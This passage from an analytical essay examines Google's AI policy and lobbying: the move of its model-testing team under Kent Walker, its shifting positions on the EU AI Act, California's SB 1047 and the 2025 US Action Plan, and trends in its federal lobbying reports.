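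Walker isn't responsible for shipping Gemini, and he reports to Pichai, as Kavukcuoglu does. If his testers found something alarming, he could take it straight to the chief executive. This is the best argument for the transfer, although Google didn't make it in its public statement. The argument depends on Walker being willing to hold up a product that his lawyers defend and his lobbyists promote, and there is no public case of him doing so since the move.

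The old arrangement also mixed these jobs more than the dispute suggests, so the mixing didn't begin with Walker. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, oversees its legal, public policy and frontier safety governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. The biography doesn't show whether the responsibility team also reported to him.

The staff have the stronger case on who should see models early, and the best evidence for it comes from Google. In 2024 it moved responsibility researchers into DeepMind because it wanted them near the models. It has not explained why being near them matters less now that the models are more capable. A tester in another division can still run a fixed set of tests on a finished model, but is likely to miss the ordinary talk among developers about a new training method or a strange result, which is often how people learn that they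 need a new test.

Google could fix much of this by giving the team a written right to examine models during training, with enough time before launch to repeat a worrying test. This would help the team more than a particular place on the organisation chart. No such guarantee is public.

The risk that research will be kept private is greatest for studies of chatbots and their users. If the team found that a chatbot makes some lonely people worse off, outside researchers and parents would want to know. But Google's litigators might worry that the study would be used against the company in court, and its lobbyists might worry that it would lead to new legislation. The researchers, litigators and lobbyists all now work for Walker, who would have good professional reasons to keep the study private even if he thought it was excellent.

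Global Affairs already has a large say in what the public learns about Google's safety work. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, signed the foreword to Google's responsibility report (Google, 2024). But Google's researchers had trouble publishing unwelcome findings long before this transfer. The company revised its review of research papers after the departure of someone it called "a prominent researcher". This was almost certainly Timnit Gebru, who worked in the research division rather than Global Affairs and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

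Employees who can't publish inside the company may want to speak after leaving it. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, whose resignation led Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff. The reversal may make it easier for a departing tester to describe a problem in public, but the model could have been in use for months by then.

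## How AI became a leading subject of Google's dealings with governments

In its first detailed request to governments about AI, Google mostly asked for guidance. *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, published in early 2019, argued that self-regulation and existing rules would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". For example, medical regulators already oversaw medical software, and liability law already covered faulty products. Google asked governments to clarify how well an AI system should explain its decisions, how to judge fairness, what counts as a careful safety check, when a human must stay involved, and who is liable for harm.

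Google suggested that governments create safety certification marks, set minimum standards for explanations in each industry, and specify which decisions no machine should make alone. It also suggested capping liability in fields where fear of lawsuits might keep useful products off the market.

ETCentric's *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019) gives the main objection in its title. That is slightly unfair, since a ban on fully automated decisions would probably need a law. But Google was asking governments to trust companies less than a year after its own employees protested its military AI work. The European Union was not persuaded, and proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

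Google's position also changed. In a later, undated paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, the company wrote that self-regulation was vital but "not enough". From then on, it argued mainly about what the law should cover and who should have to obey it.

### Who answers for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can write a letter, summarise a medical record or rank job applicants. If an employer uses one to reject applicants unfairly, a regulator could hold either the employer or the model's developer responsible. Google wanted the organisation using the AI to assess the risk, because only that organisation knows what it uses the system for. The supplier of a multipurpose component could describe how it worked and its limits, but was "in no position to conduct the risk assessment".

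This is a good argument about hiring software. It is much weaker for dangers that come with the model itself, since an employer can't find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Google now tests its own models for this risk. The paper was about "component systems", though, and its argument fits an image-recognition tool better than a modern chatbot.

The EU rejected the broad version of Google's position in the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's rules still depend on how people use a system, but developers of general-purpose models must document their models, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

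Google repeated the argument in its November 2023 *Opportunity Agenda*, which, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, recommended holding accountable whichever party had the most control over preventing a harm. By 2025 Google was telling the US government that developers should bear no responsibility for misuse by customers or end users.

### Existing regulators or a new agency

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google published *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Walker (2023) introduced it in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* as a plan for opportunity, responsibility and security. That March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Google replied that calls for a halt were unlikely to work and risked losing AI's benefits.

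In this paper, Google went further than in the one from 2019 and accepted legal duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose use could seriously harm people or property or cut people off from essential services. Companies would have to document these systems, have independent experts assess them, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. But the experts could be the company's own employees, and a company that broke the rules would get a chance to fix the problem.

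Google wanted existing regulators to enforce all this, with a bank regulator handling AI in banking and a medical regulator handling AI in medicine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards but can't punish anyone, would advise them. Walker called this a "hub-and-spoke model", according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, and said that each sector needed regulators who understood that sector. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models.

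One objection to regulating AI sector by sector is that some dangers aren't confined to one sector. A model that helps people write computer viruses threatens both banks and hospitals, but neither banking nor health regulators have an obvious right to inspect it before release, and NIST can only ask to do so. Google still got most of what it wanted, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI worked largely through existing agencies and the government put its new AI Safety Institute inside NIST.

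Before that order, in July 2023, Google and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, including with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect their models from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated material. The commitments let the companies show that they could act before Congress did. Critics objected that the promises were vague and carried no penalty. The executive order made one part compulsory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

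Walker had meanwhile begun to emphasize AI's benefits more. In *An opportunity agenda for AI* (2023), published two weeks after Biden's order, he wrote that it was time to "widen the aperture" of governments' work on AI.

### California and the case against state laws

By June 2024, Google was more worried about the states than about Congress. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) counted more than 600 AI bills in US states, asked for "truly national approaches", and endorsed five bills in Congress. He also wanted lawmakers to step in "at points of actual harm" instead of restricting research, and compared a single AI regulator to a "Department of Engines".

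California's SB 1047 was close to the opposite of what he wanted. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, whatever people used them for. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Google opposed the bill. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought only the developer could prevent the worst harms, because nobody else can change a model before its release.

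Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, which is close to Google's argument. Many other companies and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so it would be wrong to credit Google with the veto. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

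### What Google asked of the Trump administration

Google made its fullest list of requests in March 2025, when the administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) included four especially contentious requests.

| Request | Google's reason | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
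| Keep copyright exceptions that let developers train on public material | Negotiating with rights holders is slow and unpredictable | Those negotiations are how writers and publishers would get paid | The Action Plan of July 2025 left copyright out |
| Ease export controls, especially the AI Diffusion rule on advanced chips | The rule put a disproportionate burden on US cloud companies | Looser controls could let chips reach China through other countries | The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025 |
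| Override state laws on the most advanced models | Conflicting state rules would slow development | States could lose their protections before Congress wrote any | The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill |
| Have a developer's home government test its models, and other countries accept the result | Repeated tests would delay access to foreign markets | Other countries would have to trust Washington's tests of American products | The EU kept its own rules |

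Google's one clear success, on the Diffusion rule, is weak evidence of its influence. Chip makers and other cloud companies also disliked the rule, and the new administration had little attachment to something the Biden administration had issued in its last week. After the Senate vote, the Trump administration took Google's side on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, although an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

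Other requests were closer to ordinary business. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the main near-term limit on building AI infrastructure, and asked for faster permits and more transmission lines. It also urged the government to buy AI from several suppliers and to fight "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" in government software, a request most likely aimed at Microsoft. This was awkward because Google was then fighting the Justice Department over its own monopoly in search, but the two positions don't strictly conflict.

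Fortune (2025) noted that Google didn't oppose federal regulation if it dealt with specific uses of AI, which had been Google's view for years. Google had also complained of a "patchwork" of rules since 2019. At first it meant differences between countries, and it proposed flexible international norms that would also prevent a "race to the bottom". In 2025 it used the word for the rules of American states, which it wanted to override.

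Google's position on copyright hardened more clearly. In May 2023 it paired fair use with "choice and control" for publishers. In June 2024 Walker wrote that website owners should be able to opt out of AI training with machine-readable tools. The copyright passage in the March 2025 submission includes neither "choice and control" nor an opt-out for rights holders. Google may still have supported the opt-out, but it had stopped presenting it as a counterpart to fair use.

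Google's tone also changed, and it now complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Some of this was surely meant to please the administration, which had asked for a plan to secure American "dominance". Google still wanted the government to be able to test advanced models for national security dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it wanted those tests to be voluntary.

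### Signing Europe's code

A few months later Google accepted European rules much like those it had asked Washington to resist. The EU had written a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models could sign to show they were complying with the AI Act. It covered transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Walker announced on July 30, 2025 that Google would sign, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

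Google said it signed because doing so would help Europeans get good AI tools and because the final code was better than earlier drafts. Signing also had practical benefits, since the AI Act binds Google either way and the European Commission had promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Many writers' and artists' groups thought its copyright chapter was too weak. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, three days after Walker's announcement, with fines possible from August 2026.

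So Google's requests don't reliably predict which rules it will accept. It asked the US government to fight foreign testing and disclosure rules, then agreed to a version of them when the alternative was being subject to the same law without the code's advantages.

Google's public position in 2026 is vaguer. On its policy page, updated that February, Google asks for "flexible policies that drive innovation while providing appropriate safeguards", a description that supporters of almost any AI law could apply to it. The passage doesn't mention state laws. According to Quiver Quantitative, Google's lobbying report for the first quarter included the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which would make developers report the copyrighted works they train on. Google's earlier objections to broad disclosure rules suggest that it opposes the bill, but lobbying reports don't show whether a company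 supports or opposes a bill.

### AI in Google's lobbying reports

Those reports do show which subjects Google raised with the federal government. Google listed no item that named AI in the third or fourth quarter of 2017. Its only entry under science in the third-quarter report was on science and engineering in general. In the third quarter of 2024, Google listed 30 entries under science, and 18 of them named AI.

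The table counts entries containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" anywhere in a report. It separates general subjects, such as "Generative AI and copyright", from named bills, and counts a bill once even if both houses of Congress had a version.

| Quarter | General AI subjects | Bills naming AI | Privacy, competition and content items beside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 0 | 0 | Email Privacy Act; antitrust law; sex-trafficking bills |
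| October–December 2017 | 0 | 0 | Email Privacy Act; antitrust law; sex-trafficking bills |
| October–December 2018 | At least 1 | Unclear | Privacy; antitrust |
| July–September 2024 | At least 8 | At least 18 | American Privacy Rights Act; app store competition; content moderation |
| October–December 2025 | At least 8 | At least 13 | Children's privacy; advertising competition; content moderation |

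The 2018 row comes from Fortune (2019), which found AI among dozens of subjects, including the opioid crisis and immigration. AI was therefore on Google's list four years before ChatGPT, but easy to overlook. *Google's First-Quarter Lobbying Expenditures Top $5 Million* (Consumer Watchdog, 2018) summarised an earlier report from that year and highlighted privacy, competition, advertising and sex trafficking.

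These quarters show that the list grew a great deal between 2018 and 2024, but they don't show in which year. The count also misses some AI lobbying. In 2017 Google lobbied on self-driving cars, which depend on AI. In late 2025 it listed bills on electricity grids and construction permits, which matter to its data centres, and the GUARD Act, which concerns children's use of AI chatbots.

A bigger problem is that the reports don't divide spending among subjects. A bill a lobbyist mentioned once gets the same single line as one the team worked on for months. The lobbyists' names don't help either, because in the late 2025 report the same seven people appear under both science and consumer protection, and six of them also appear under competition.

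With those limits, the reports support calling AI a leading subject but not the dominant one. In late 2025, the consumer protection section alone listed 15 bills with "children", "teenagers" or similar words in their titles, about as many as the AI bills in the whole report. Two bills, including the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, are in both groups.

The subjects of the AI bills had also changed. In the 2024 report, 15 of the 18 were listed under science, and many of those dealt with research, education or training. In late 2025, only six of the 13 were listed under science. Five were under consumer protection, including one to protect AI whistleblowers, and another, the GAIN AI Act, concerned exports of advanced chips. Two quarters are limited evidence, but they suggest that Google was spending less of its effort on how government could promote AI and more on rules for companies that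 sell it.

### Why the subject grew

The growth of AI within Google's business is the simplest explanation, but Google's plans alone were evidently not enough to put AI on its lobbyists' list. Pichai was already calling Google an "AI-first" company in 2017, when its lobbying reports didn't name AI at all. Google's lobbying had followed changes in its business before. Transport Topics' *Google Lobbying Shifts to Transport* found the company lobbying more on transport, aviation and health as its self-driving cars, drones and biotech research moved out of the laboratory.

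Legislators' activity explains the timing better. Of the 26 AI entries in the 2024 report, 18 were bills written by members of Congress, which Google had to follow whether or not it wanted new AI laws. The other eight were general subjects, and these were the same in late 2025, so nearly all the change between the two reports came from bills being added or dropped. Google's complaint about 600 state bills also supports this explanation.

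The third explanation is that AI gave Google a pleasant subject to discuss with governments that were suing it. Walker described a "virtuous cycle" in which officials who use AI tools make better AI policy, in a January 2025 Reuters interview reprinted in Claims Journal as *Google Pushes Global Agenda to Educate Workers, Lawmakers on AI*. Google had announced a $120 million fund for AI education the previous September. Walker and Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, were travelling more to discuss policy with governments. Walker also hoped the federal government would adopt training schemes that worked, such as one that prepares community college students for jobs building data centres.

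A minister who wants new jobs and better public services has a reason to meet Google about AI, even while the government's competition lawyers are preparing a case against Google. Claims Journal reported that Google's executives saw an opportunity to "shape the narrative" about a technology that many people feared would take their jobs. Training officials to use AI may well improve policy, as Walker argued, but it also familiarizes them with the products of a company they may have to regulate.

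Competition did not take up less room in Google's lobbying as AI took up more, which suggests that Google was not mainly trying to change the subject from competition. Its lobbying reports for late 2017 and late 2025 both contain the entry "Competition regulation and antitrust law, domestically and internationally". Google also could not have kept the two subjects apart in court. The Justice Department asked for limits on Google's AI business as part of its search case, and in September 2025 Judge Mehta barred exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for search.

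Google's wish for a friendlier conversation therefore explains how it talks about AI better than it explains how often it has to discuss it. When Axios described the company's lobbying in January 2026, its list of subjects began with AI and also included quantum computing, trade, content moderation, health technology, privacy, children's online safety and taxes. Google's lobbyists had added AI to their work but still had to cover most of their other subjects.
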